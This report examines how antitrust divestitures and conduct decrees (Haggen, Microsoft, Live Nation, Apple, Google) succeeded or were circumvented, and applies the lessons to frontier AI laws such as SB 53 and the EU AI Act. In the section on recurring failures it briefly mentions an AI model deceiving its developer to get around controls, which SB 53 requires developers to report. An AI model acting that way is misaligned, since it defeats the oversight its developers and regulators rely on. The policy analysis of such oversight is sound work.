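Early merger divestitures mostly failed. They ought to be easier than breakups, because the businesses were separate until recently or have not yet combined. But Kenneth Elzinga found that 35 of 39 orders in cases about mergers before 1960 had failed to establish an independent competitor in reasonable time, and Robert Rogowsky rated more than 80% of 104 later orders unsuccessful. On average, the divestitures took place more than five years after the merger, by which time the merged company might have closed factories and dismissed staff. The HSR Act of 1976 dealt with much of this problem by requiring advance notice of mergers and a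 waiting period.

*A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (Davidson and Licker 1999), an FTC staff report, was the agency's first systematic check of whether divestiture outcomes had improved. It covered 35 orders from fiscal years 1990 to 1994, under which 50 buyers acquired assets. Staff interviewed 37 of the buyers and, where they could, the sellers. They counted a divestiture as a success if the buyer had started operating in the market fairly quickly and was able to compete there. By this test, 28 of the 37 (76%) succeeded. Because the outcomes for the other 13 are unknown, the true rate for all 50 could be from 56% to 82%.

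Nineteen of the 22 buyers of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with nine of the other 15 buyers, who received only selected assets such as a brand name, a patent licence or some equipment. An ongoing business came with customers, and usually staff and a working site, so the buyer could trade from the next day. If the type of package made no difference, a gap at least this wide in favour of ongoing businesses would still occur about one time in thirteen, so the figures alone do not settle whether the type of package affected success.

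The interviews help explain the failures. Sellers had little reason to help a future competitor, and some buyers suspected that sellers had picked them because they looked weak. One buyer depended on the seller to make its product until its own factory was ready, but the seller's production line soon stopped for an unusually long time. Another buyer was entitled to technical help but got an employee who had never worked with the equipment.

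FTC staff had assumed that buyers would protect themselves, so they took a signed contract as evidence that the package was good enough. But even large, experienced companies misjudged what they were buying, and some gave up protections for fear of losing what they thought was a bargain. Nineteen of the 37 buyers had dealings with the seller after the sale. In six cases this kept the buyer from competing, in seven it did less serious harm, and in six the buyer could not have succeeded without it. Prohibiting all such dealings, the simplest way to make a divestiture self-sufficient, would therefore have caused some of the successful divestitures to fail.

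In response, the FTC shortened its deadlines, asked buyers for business plans and appointed outsiders to monitor transfers of technology. It also required an upfront buyer more often, meaning one it approves before accepting the settlement. The FTC (2017) examined its orders from 2006 to 2012, using detailed case studies for 50 of them. In these, it counted a remedy as successful if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years, which is a harder test than whether the buyer survived. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded. Sales of selected assets in mergers between competitors succeeded only about 70% of the time, even though the FTC had often approved the buyer in advance.

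However, around 20% of the case-study orders failed, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies*. The handover also seems to matter. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, 78% of orders succeeded where buyers had raised no concerns about the process, compared with 56% where they had.

Meanwhile, European Commission staff had carried out their own review, *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), which covered 96 remedies from 40 merger decisions made between 1996 and 2000. They interviewed 145 sellers, buyers, trustees and others, and assessed whether each remedy had achieved its competition objective, whether the divested business was still operating three to five years later, and how its market share had changed. A news report of the time, *Merger Control*, gives the overall results.

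| Study | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Licker | Buyer soon operating and able to compete | 76% of 37 divestitures |
| FTC, 2017 | Competition kept at or soon restored to its pre-merger level | About 80% of 50 orders |
| Kopke and colleagues | Remedy clearly achieved its competition objective | 57% effective, 24% partially effective, 7% ineffective, the rest unclear |

The percentages are not comparable. Davidson and Licker would count a divestiture as a success if the buyer survived for years, even if it charged as much as the merged company. The European figure rises to 81% if partially effective remedies are included. In 2002 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that without more current evidence the FTC could not say its divestitures had restored competition. The economist John Kwoka has compared price changes after divestitures with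 those after conduct remedies, which none of the three studies does.

The European results are most useful for understanding why divestitures fail. Kopke and colleagues found a serious problem with the scope of the divested business in 79% of the 84 divestitures they examined. Most often the package left out something the business needed, such as a supply of parts from a factory the seller kept. Sometimes the seller handed over an ageing product and kept its replacement. The parties usually resolved these problems, but every divestiture that was ineffective or only partially effective had a scope problem.

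Problems with unsuitable buyers were less common than scope problems but harder to fix. The parties eventually resolved about two-thirds of the scope problems but only six of 18 buyer problems. The business could also deteriorate before it was sold, and at least 31 of the divestitures raised doubts about whether the seller had looked after it properly. The study recommended closer supervision during this period, and Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?* credits the study with a major overhaul of EU policy. According to the guide *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, all divestiture remedies include some conduct obligations.

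### Albertsons, Safeway and Haggen

The FTC had learned most of these lessons by 2015, but one of its largest supermarket divestitures still collapsed within the year. Albertsons and Safeway had proposed a $9.2 billion merger. The FTC expected it to harm competition in 130 local markets in eight western states, according to the case summary in *In the Matter of Cerberus Institutional Partners V, LP*. The companies agreed to sell 168 stores to settle the case.

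The largest buyer was Haggen, a small chain from Washington State, which bought 146 of the stores. It paid $300 million, according to HeraldNet's *Inside the Haggen grocery chain's spectacular acquisition failure*, or about $2 million a store. The FTC approved all four buyers in advance, set deadlines of 60 to 150 days for the handover and ordered the sellers to run the stores normally until then. It also appointed a monitor, and its commissioners approved the settlement 5–0 (FTC, 2015).

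The merger closed on January 30, 2015. Haggen then grew from 18 stores in Washington and Oregon to 164 across the West, as Food Logistics' *Haggen Stores Struggles With Acquisition After FTC Okays Abertsons/Safeway Merger* reports. Court papers collected by Applied Antitrust show that Haggen sued Albertsons on September 1, 2015, accusing it of sabotaging the handover, which Albertsons denied. Haggen filed for bankruptcy the same month and announced that it would close 26 of its new stores.

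The remedy then began to reverse. Haggen's contract had limited Albertsons' hiring of staff from the stores it had sold, but the FTC let the two companies change those terms because of the closures. In November a judge allowed Albertsons to buy back 33 of the stores, according to *Albertsons to Buy Back 33 Stores It Sold as Part of Merger* (2015). Albertsons later bought Haggen's last 29 stores.

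Each store was a working business with staff and customers, so the package looked like the kind that usually succeeds. But a supermarket also depends on warehouses, purchasing, pricing systems and a name that shoppers know. Haggen had built these for 18 stores in the Northwest and suddenly needed them for nine times as many, some in southern California. A package of working stores may therefore not count as an ongoing business when one looks at the whole chain.

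Haggen's problem was probably its ninefold growth in a few months rather than its small size. Davidson and Licker found that small buyers did at least as well as large ones. The FTC's monitor could check whether Albertsons kept its promises, but could not make Haggen run its Arizona supermarkets well. An FTC speech from about 2000 had acknowledged that predicting whether a buyer will replace a lost competitor takes detailed knowledge of the industry, and that antitrust lawyers and economists may not be the best people to do it.

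The FTC's published record does not reflect this failure. Hughes Hubbard points out that the 2017 study stopped at 2012, so it missed both the Albertsons order and a 2013 order on the car-rental company Hertz, where the buyer of the divested business also went bankrupt within a year.

### What carries over to a model-keyed rule

In the cases and studies, the outcome depended mainly on what the authorities included in the separated business, who bought it and how well the aftermath was supervised. A model-keyed AI rule involves no buyer, because nothing is sold when a model crosses a compute threshold. The success rates of divestitures therefore do not show how often such a rule would work.

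Rules for frontier AI would face the same difficulty in drawing lines. The Standard Oil decree followed the company's internal boundaries, which were easy to find but had little to do with competition. Legislators choose training compute because it is also easy to identify, and they risk dividing dangerous models from harmless ones in the wrong place. The AT&T decree's line between local and long-distance calls, sensible in 1982, made much less sense once people were using the internet. A compute threshold could go out of date faster because training methods change quickly, and its drafters should expect a steady flow of disputes like the roughly 300 requests that reached Judge Greene. An official would need the authority and staff to settle those disputes in less than four years.

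FTC staff relied on buyers' self-interest to reveal what was missing from a divestiture package, and this check proved weaker than they expected. A regulator that receives a developer's compute total and safety tests lacks even that check, because no buyer stands to lose money by missing the gaps.

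## How conduct decrees were monitored and circumvented

Many antitrust lawyers distrust conduct remedies because the firm keeps its reason to misbehave. In the railway example, a ban on mistreating rival train operators works only if the chance of detection times the penalty for a breach (p × F) exceeds the gain from the breach (G). Kwoka (2016), in *Merger Remedies*, writes that a divestiture uses a firm's incentives, while a conduct remedy works "only by defying them".

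The size of G only partly explains whether conduct rules fail. Microsoft, Live Nation and Apple all kept a large G while under court orders, yet their compliance varied a good deal, in Microsoft's case even between clauses of the same decree. Much depended on how the court had worded the order and on whether anyone could notice a breach.

### Microsoft

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, largely by keeping rival browsers off new computers. A browser could run programs on any operating system, which might have made it easier to leave Windows. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company split in two. A year later the appeals court upheld the main finding against Microsoft but overturned the breakup, and the Justice Department then agreed to a conduct decree with Microsoft. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved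 the five-year decree in November 2002.

The decree barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing a rival's browser or media player, and Microsoft had to let makers and users hide its own. Other terms required Microsoft to do something new. The most demanding was to license its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges data with a Microsoft server, so that competitors' servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's did.

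A technical committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft's compliance. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. The committee had offices at Microsoft, could read its source code and interview its staff, and hired its own engineers, all at Microsoft's expense. But the government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court.

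The protocols caused a great deal of trouble, much more than the prohibitions did. A licence is useless without a manual that explains how the protocol works, and the committee's engineers found Microsoft's manuals incomplete and full of errors. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation and to extend the protocol provisions by two years. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions over Microsoft's objection, because competitors still lacked complete and usable manuals more than five years after the decree began. A further extension followed in 2009, and the decree expired in May 2011, after eight and a half years.

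Kollar-Kotelly did not intend the 2008 extension as a punishment. The protocols had developed inside Windows over many years and were hard to document. Microsoft also had little reason to hurry, because competitors' servers worked less well with Windows until the documentation was finished. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such a delay is deliberate, so a duty to produce something complicated is harder to enforce than a ban.

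In 2009 Microsoft made a binding promise to the European Commission to show Windows users a screen offering other browsers. A Windows update left the screen out for about 15 million people from May 2011 to July 2012, which Microsoft called a technical error. With no engineers on site, the Commission relied on the company's own reports and took more than a year to find out about the fault, although it was visible to anyone with an affected computer. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013.

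The American decree's effect is difficult to determine. Internet Explorer's share of browser use fell from more than 90% when the decree began to roughly half when it ended. The decree protected computer makers that wanted to install other browsers, but many people downloaded Firefox and Chrome themselves.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Ticketmaster sells tickets for most large American concert venues, usually under exclusive contracts of three to five years. Live Nation is the country's largest concert promoter, so it hires the artists, bears the financial risk and often chooses the venue. When the two companies agreed to merge in 2009, an obvious danger was that the merged company would tell venues to use Ticketmaster or lose Live Nation's concerts.

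The Justice Department allowed Ticketmaster and Live Nation to merge under a ten-year decree, which a court entered in July 2010. The companies had to give up some assets, but the court described the restrictions on conduct as the essence of the judgment. The merged company could not retaliate against a venue for using another ticket seller, or make concerts conditional on a venue using Ticketmaster. It could still bundle its services and use its "business judgment" when competing for customers. The department could inspect the company's records, but no independent monitor oversaw the company.

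The Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) alleged that Live Nation executives had been breaking both rules since 2012, most recently in March 2019. It described episodes at six venues without naming them, to protect those that had given evidence. Live Nation denied the allegations.

One venue asked for bids on a ticketing contract in 2017. According to the department, the Live Nation promoter who decided where to place concerts in the region came to a meeting and threatened to withhold concerts from the venue. Live Nation had expected to book three or four shows a year there, but booked none in the year after the venue chose a competitor. Live Nation stopped calling another venue after it chose a competitor. A month later, that venue signed with Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation began planning concerts there again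 because the venue was "back in the family".

Such cases are hard to prove because promoters move concerts for many legitimate reasons. Suppose a venue's bookings arrive at random and average four a year. A year with none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it would look suspicious, but a year with two or fewer would happen about 24% of the time. A company that halved a venue's concerts would therefore leave little evidence in the figures. A venue that reported a spoken threat would risk its relationship with the largest promoter in the country.

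After enough threats, the company may not need to make any more, and a monitor who reads its emails would then have no new threats to find. One of the six venues received a competitive offer from another ticket seller but renewed with Ticketmaster because switching seemed too risky. The department believed that venues across the industry had come to expect retaliation.

The parties also disagreed about what the decree meant. Kwoka explains in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Remedies* (2020) that the company read the ban on withholding "Live Nation Entertainment Events" as a ban only on withholding all of them, which would let it withhold some concerts from a venue as long as it supplied others. The department thought the original wording was already clear, but agreed to replace it with language that covered one or more concerts.

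The amended decree of January 2020 changed more than the wording. It ran until the end of 2025 and provided for:

- an independent monitor, an internal compliance officer and protection for whistleblowers
- a notice to every venue at the start of ticketing negotiations, inviting it to report violations
- a lower standard of proof, so that the government only had to show that a violation was more likely than not
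- a penalty of $1 million for violating either rule in negotiations with a venue

Live Nation also paid $3 million towards the government's costs, but nothing for the alleged violations. The head of the Antitrust Division said in the Justice Department's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020) that the department was holding the company accountable, but Kwoka thought the company had "simply gotten away with it".

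The new penalty was probably too small. As an invented example, if an arena sells 600,000 tickets a year and Ticketmaster makes a profit of $3 on each, a four-year contract is worth $7.2 million. If Ticketmaster kept that contract through threats and retaliation, breaking both rules, the penalty would be $2 million, which would not deter it even if detection were certain. Contempt proceedings could cost the company more, but only if someone brought them.

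In May 2024 the department and a group of states sued Live Nation for monopolisation and asked for structural relief. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Sues to Break Up Live Nation, Ticketmaster 'Monopoly'*, the plaintiffs acknowledged in their complaint that the decree had addressed a different claim, but argued that it had "failed to restrain" the company from breaking other antitrust laws. The trial began on March 2, 2026, two months after the amended decree was due to expire.

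A week later the department settled. Under the main terms, as listed in Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026), Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster and the anti-retaliation decree would continue for another eight years. Live Nation would also sell 13 venues, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years, cap service fees at its own amphitheatres at 15% and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims. Six states accepted the deal, but 33 others and the District of Columbia continued with the trial, as Paul Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* (2026) reports.

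On April 15 the jury found for those states on every claim, including that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues. It put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the Clayton Act triples to $5.16. The verdict suggests that nearly 16 years of conduct rules, even with a monitor for the last few, had not made ticketing competitive, though the jury did not have to decide whether Live Nation had broken the decree.

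By late November 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian had not decided whether to approve the federal settlement. The states want Ticketmaster separated from Live Nation, and the remedies trial could begin in February 2027. Live Nation plans to appeal, which could delay any breakup into 2028. The Justice Department cites this delay in arguing that its settlement will help artists and venues much sooner than the states' victory can, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*.

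That is a reasonable argument if the new terms work. AEG (2026), which competes with Live Nation in both promotion and ticketing, told the court that the earlier decrees had shown how hard it is to detect and remedy Live Nation's conduct. Another competitor, SeatGeek, said it had offered venues "retaliation insurance" against the loss of Live Nation's concerts, according to ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026). Both companies would gain from a breakup, but their evidence is consistent with what the department alleged in 2020.

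### Apple and purchases outside the App Store

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. After a trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by forbidding apps from telling customers about other ways to pay. Her September 2021 injunction ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led customers to other payment methods.

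Appeals kept the injunction on hold until January 2024. Apple then allowed links but charged a 27% commission on purchases that a customer made within seven days of following one, compared with its usual 30% inside an app. Small developers paid lower rates for both. Apple also restricted where links could appear and how they could look, and showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app.

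The commission made the links nearly worthless to developers. On a $10 purchase, a developer paying the usual rate kept $7.00 if the customer bought inside the app and $7.30 if the customer bought through a link. For link purchases, however, the developer also had to pay someone else to process the payment. If that cost 3%, or 30 cents, the developer kept the same $7.00 and had probably lost some customers at the warning screen. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

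The injunction had no monitor, so Epic went back to court in March 2024. Gonzalez Rogers held hearings and ordered Apple to hand over internal documents, which showed that it had considered and rejected less restrictive options. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully violated the injunction and that one of its finance executives had lied under oath. She referred the matter to federal prosecutors, banned any commission on purchases outside apps and barred most restrictions on links. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a complete ban on commissions went too far, and it sent the case back to her to decide what Apple could charge.

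Apple's case fits the incentive argument well, but it also shows that detection isn't always the problem. Live Nation's alleged threats were made in private, while Apple announced its 27% commission on the day the injunction took effect, so Epic knew about it immediately. Epic also had plenty of money for lawyers and did not depend on Apple's goodwill as a concert venue depends on Live Nation's. The violation still lasted more than 15 months. The contempt order did not make Apple hand back what it had earned in the meantime, so the cost of the breach, F, was small even though p was close to one.

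The injunction also left Apple a loophole, because it barred Apple from prohibiting links but didn't mention what Apple could charge for them. The appeals court agreed that Apple could not use a price to defeat the purpose of the order. If the 2021 injunction had dealt with commissions, it might have prevented years of litigation, but the judge would have had to set or supervise a price, which courts usually try to avoid.

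### Kwoka's comparison of prices

Cases that end up in court are a poor guide to how conduct remedies perform on average, because a decree that works seldom produces a lawsuit. Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, approached the question more systematically in a 2015 book, which compiled published studies of completed mergers. Most such studies compare the price change in the affected market with the change in a similar market where no merger took place:

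effect = (price change after the merger) − (price change in the comparison market).

A fully effective remedy should produce no net price increase. Kwoka's 2016 slides show the American results alongside those of a European study that used the same method.

| Mergers | Average price effect |
|---|---|
| United States, all | 7.2% |
| United States, divestiture | 7.1% |
| United States, conduct remedy | 16.0% |
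| EU, all 27 mergers | 3.0% |
| EU, cleared without a remedy | 5.1% |
| EU, cleared with a remedy | 0.6% |

Critics of conduct remedies often cite the 16.0% figure. Kwoka's book drew on about 50 studies and 120 price estimates, but few of them concerned mergers with remedies. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, counts only six cases with divestitures and four with conduct remedies.

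Vita and Osinski, colleagues at the FTC, had already criticized the book in a longer review, *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. They objected that some of the mergers dated from the 1970s, that other agencies had handled several of them, and that some of the underlying studies did not test the remedy. Their main statistical complaint was that Kwoka took simple averages and gave no standard errors, so readers could not tell a real difference from noise.

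The usual method gives more weight to more precise estimates. If study i finds an effect xᵢ with standard error sᵢ, the weighted average is

Σ(xᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ(1 / sᵢ²).

Suppose one study finds a 2% price increase with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and another finds a 30% increase with a standard error of 10 points. The simple average is 16%, while the weighted average is about 2.3%. With only four cases, one imprecise study could produce most of Kwoka's result. The example exaggerates the difference, however. If mergers' effects really do vary widely, the standard method adds that variation to each study's error, which brings the weights closer together.

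Kwoka replied in 2017 that the old cases were good evidence and that the weighting method was not feasible for studies of this kind, which often report several estimates for one merger. Vita answered that economists use the method regularly and that the textbook Kwoka had relied on recommends it. Kwoka conceded that one merger did not belong among the divestitures. Removing it reduced their average from 7.0% to 5.6%. The correction makes conduct remedies look worse by comparison, but it also shows that the figures are fragile, since a single case had raised the divestiture average by a quarter. By Vita's account, Kwoka conceded three such cases in all, which would leave seven divestitures.

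Both reviewers worked for an agency whose record the book criticised, but they are right that seven cases cannot establish that conduct remedies lead to price increases more than twice as large.

Even a large sample would have a selection problem, because agencies do not assign remedies at random. According to Kwoka's slides, agencies tend to use conduct remedies where a divestiture would be impractical. Two airlines may overlap on a few routes, for example, but a buyer could not run a single route cheaply without the rest of the network. Such mergers might raise prices more than others whatever the agency did.

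Suppose that conduct remedies reduced the price increase from one group of mergers from 20% to 16%, and divestitures reduced the increase from another group from 8% to 7%. The conduct remedies would have prevented four percentage points of price increases and the divestitures only one, although the published averages would make divestitures look more effective. The bias could also favour conduct remedies, if agencies accept promises about behaviour mainly when they expect little harm. To separate the effect of a remedy from that of the underlying merger, researchers would need to know how much prices would have risen without any remedy, and the seven cases do not provide that.

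The EU figures are encouraging for remedies in general, but they too combine structural and conduct remedies, and most EU merger remedies are at least partly structural.

Kwoka and Waller's *Fix It or Forget It* has since proposed a stricter policy, under which agencies would refuse all conduct remedies, accept only limited divestitures and stop negotiating during a review. Merging companies would have to solve any competition problem before they filed. This would spare agencies from monitoring promises, but it doesn't obviously apply to a monopolist that has already broken the law.

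### Where conduct remedies have worked

One of the best-documented successes is the 1956 decree that settled an earlier case against AT&T. The company kept both its telephone network and its equipment maker, but had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents to American companies for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), the economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer compared later inventions based on these patents with those based on similar patents outside the decree. They found a lasting increase in inventions based on the decree's patents.

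But the increase came only outside telecommunications. AT&T's local companies bought most of the country's telephone equipment, and they bought it from AT&T's equipment maker, so a competitor with a free licence still had few customers. In other industries, AT&T had no business to protect and no reason to obstruct anyone. The conduct remedy therefore worked only where AT&T had no incentive to exclude competitors, which strongly supports the incentive argument.

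Canada's equal-access rule for long-distance calls is evidence that conduct rules can work. Competitors grew quickly even though Bell Canada was not broken up and still had an incentive to favour its own service. A telephone call is a simple product, so competitors could quickly tell whether their customers' calls were going through, and they could complain to a permanent regulator.

These features resemble the conditions in which Kwoka expects conduct remedies to work better: simple, standardised products, separation between the units involved, outside monitors, and technology that does not change too quickly. Frontier AI products are not simple or standardised, and the technology changes too quickly. A legislature can provide for outside monitors, and Microsoft's experience suggests that they need technical staff and access to the company's systems. The court in the Google Search case ordered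 a technical committee similar to the one in the Microsoft case.

The French competition authority has used conduct remedies more than most authorities. By 2020, it had accepted them alone in 36% of the mergers it had cleared since 2009 after finding a competition problem. Isabelle de Silva, then its president, told the CPI Antitrust Chronicle in 2020 that conduct remedies can take many forms and suit many situations. She added that monitoring them is often a heavy burden for the authority and the companies, and that the authority would probably use fewer in future.

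### Recurring failures and the AI duties that share them

The same few weaknesses appear in most of these decrees, and frontier AI laws have duties that are open to each of them.

| Weakness | Example from antitrust | AI duty with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Live Nation's right to use its "business judgment" | Reporting a model's deception of its developer under California's SB 53 |
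| Reliance on the firm's own information | Microsoft's reports on its European browser screen | Sending California summaries of risks from internal use |
| Slow disputes | More than 15 months to stop Apple's 27% commission | Mitigating systemic risk under the EU AI Act |
| Expiry | Live Nation's amended decree, due to end in 2025 | Following one's own published safety framework under SB 53 |
| Small penalties | $1 million for a violation by Live Nation | Most duties of large developers under SB 53 |

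SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgment first, so one that would rather not report can decide that the risk increased, but not materially, much as Live Nation could attribute a missing concert to ordinary business. Drafters cannot always remove terms that require judgment. When the Justice Department let Google buy the flight-data company ITA in 2011, it tried to define precisely which confidential information a reassigned employee could use. The decree allowed information in the employee's "unaided memory", unless the employee had memorised it on purpose. Kwoka doubts that anyone could enforce this rule.

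Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state sees the developer's conclusions but has no engineers inside the company to repeat the tests, whereas Microsoft's technical committee had engineers there to test the protocol manuals. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who may be more useful here than in the Live Nation case because an employee can know about a skipped test that no customer would notice.

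Disputes about the EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk could easily last longer than the model in question. If the Commission and a developer took 15 months to settle whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. De Silva notes that a competition authority can order interim measures to prevent harm while a case continues. An AI regulator would need a similar power, and enough technical knowledge to use it before all the facts are known.

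Statutes do not normally expire after ten years, so AI laws avoid the most obvious form of this problem. But SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, and the developer can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An inconvenient promise can therefore end much sooner than Live Nation's did. Critics have already accused some developers of breaching their published frameworks. Fixing the terms for years would cause a different problem, because safety methods change quickly. Bougette and Marty recommend that conduct remedies include clauses saying in advance when and how the terms can change. They point out that European competition authorities can currently relax such remedies but not tighten them. A developer that can revise its own framework at will is also likely to relax it.

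SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, the same figure as in Live Nation's amended decree. The penalty applies only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If delaying a release for more tests would cost a developer $5 million, a single penalty would not change its decision even if the state were certain to detect the violation.

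## Breakup or conduct order in recent technology cases

In two American monopoly cases against Google, decided while generative AI was changing the company's markets, the judges chose to regulate its conduct rather than break it up. In a case against Meta, the judge never reached the question of a remedy because the market had already changed too much. The European Union has passed a law that imposes conduct duties on the largest platforms without first requiring proof of wrongdoing.

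### Why Google kept Chrome

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine, spending more than $26 billion in 2021. Half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome, Google's own browser, that users had downloaded themselves.

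The Justice Department and a group of states asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. He refused on September 2 in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The appeals court in the Microsoft case had told judges to order divestitures only with great caution, and to require clearer proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly than they would for a conduct order. Mehta thought the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance, along with its better search results, its investments and its brand. After two trials, he could not find that the contracts' contribution was large enough to justify a sale.

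Selling Chrome would also have been a poor match for the violation. Google had built Chrome itself, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that setting Google as Chrome's default was illegal. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market in the case. Chrome also depends on Google for sign-in, data storage and security, so a buyer might have ended up with a much worse browser. Mehta called the sale "incredibly messy and highly risky". Haggen's supermarkets had failed for a similar reason, because they had depended on systems that were not sold with the stores.

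The government's economist estimated that selling Chrome would shift only about 7% of the market from Google to its competitors. She predicted that banning Google's payments for default placement, a conduct remedy, would shift up to 31%. Mehta found the 31% figure too speculative. But if the economist ranked the two remedies correctly, the structural remedy was the weaker one.

Mehta also rejected the payment ban, because it might harm other companies. Apple received an estimated $20 billion from Google in 2022. If Apple kept Google as the default after a ban because its customers preferred it, Google would get the same searches without paying. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

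He also refused to keep a forced sale of the Android operating system available as a later remedy. The plaintiffs had offered no evidence that such a sale was feasible, and their economist agreed that the idea "seemed to go too far".

### What the search judgment requires

The judgment lasts six years. The plaintiffs had asked for up to ten and Google for three. Its main terms are:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini chatbot app, and may not make its payments depend on keeping them in place for more than a year.
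- It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use its results.
- It must supply those competitors with search results and search advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own.
- It must disclose material changes to its advertising auctions.

Google had proposed little more than the contract terms. Mehta thought they would not be enough, because a popular search engine collects more data, which improves its results and attracts more users. Ending the contracts would leave Google with the advantage it had built over a decade. Sharing the data does part of what a divestiture would do but burdens Google less, because Google keeps the data it shares.

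A technical committee, similar to the one in the Microsoft case, will help the plaintiffs enforce the judgment. The Justice Department, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose two more, by majority vote if necessary. Google objected that it would effectively control only one of the five seats. Mehta replied that the committee's job was to assist the government, not to be neutral.

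The committee's work includes advising on which of Google's competitors qualify, recommending security standards for the data and auditing how competitors use Google's search results. Google wanted competitors to requalify every year, while the plaintiffs preferred audits when there were grounds for suspicion. Mehta sided with Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of December 5, which explained the final judgment. He wrote that the misuse would probably have happened already by the time anyone had a reason to start an audit. Supporters of early duties for AI developers make the same argument.

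Mehta rejected a general ban on circumvention. Federal court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and he thought that a ban on any conduct meant to frustrate the judgment's purposes gave Google too little notice. But nobody can list every evasion in advance. Apple, for example, responded to an order about links by charging a 27% commission. The federal rule on detail in injunctions does not apply to statutes, so a legislature has more freedom, although courts can strike down a statute that is too vague.

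Settling the wording took another three months. The two sides disagreed on what counted as a generative AI product. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered AI features in Gmail and Google Photos, while Google's might have missed products other than Gemini and Google Assistant. Mehta defined it as a product one of whose principal functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. This definition should last longer than a list of product names, but it leaves room for argument over whether it covers, for example, an AI agent that mainly writes software and answers questions along the way.

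The dispute continued after the judgment, with Google complaining in October 2026 that enforcers were demanding measures beyond what the court had envisioned, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have also appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The states want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that, without a ban, Google can use the profits from its past violations to buy future defaults. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

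### How generative AI affected the search ruling

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the liability trial in autumn 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

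This evidence led Mehta to broaden the remedy. He extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, so that Google could not repeat its strategy with chatbots, and let companies such as OpenAI qualify for Google's data. The evidence also made the remedy milder, because Mehta thought the hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into AI made it safer to let Google's payments continue. Some of its new competitors might be able to outbid it.

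These two uses of the evidence are in some tension. To show that Google's own proposals were too weak, Mehta pointed out that AI had not yet changed the market much. Microsoft had improved Bing with AI but won no new default contracts, and Neeva, an AI search company, had failed for lack of distribution. Yet he relied on hopes for AI when he refused the payment ban. The positions are compatible if AI was a serious but unproven threat to Google, which is probably what he believed. He admitted that judges are not well suited to predicting the future.

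### The advertising-technology case

The second case concerned the software used to sell advertising space on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to manage its space and an exchange to auction it to advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together and monopolised both markets.

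The US Department of Justice wanted Google to sell AdX, make the logic of DFP's final auction open source and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP later. It warned that conduct rules would force Google to act against its economic incentives and would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". One of its lawyers predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way", according to The Current.

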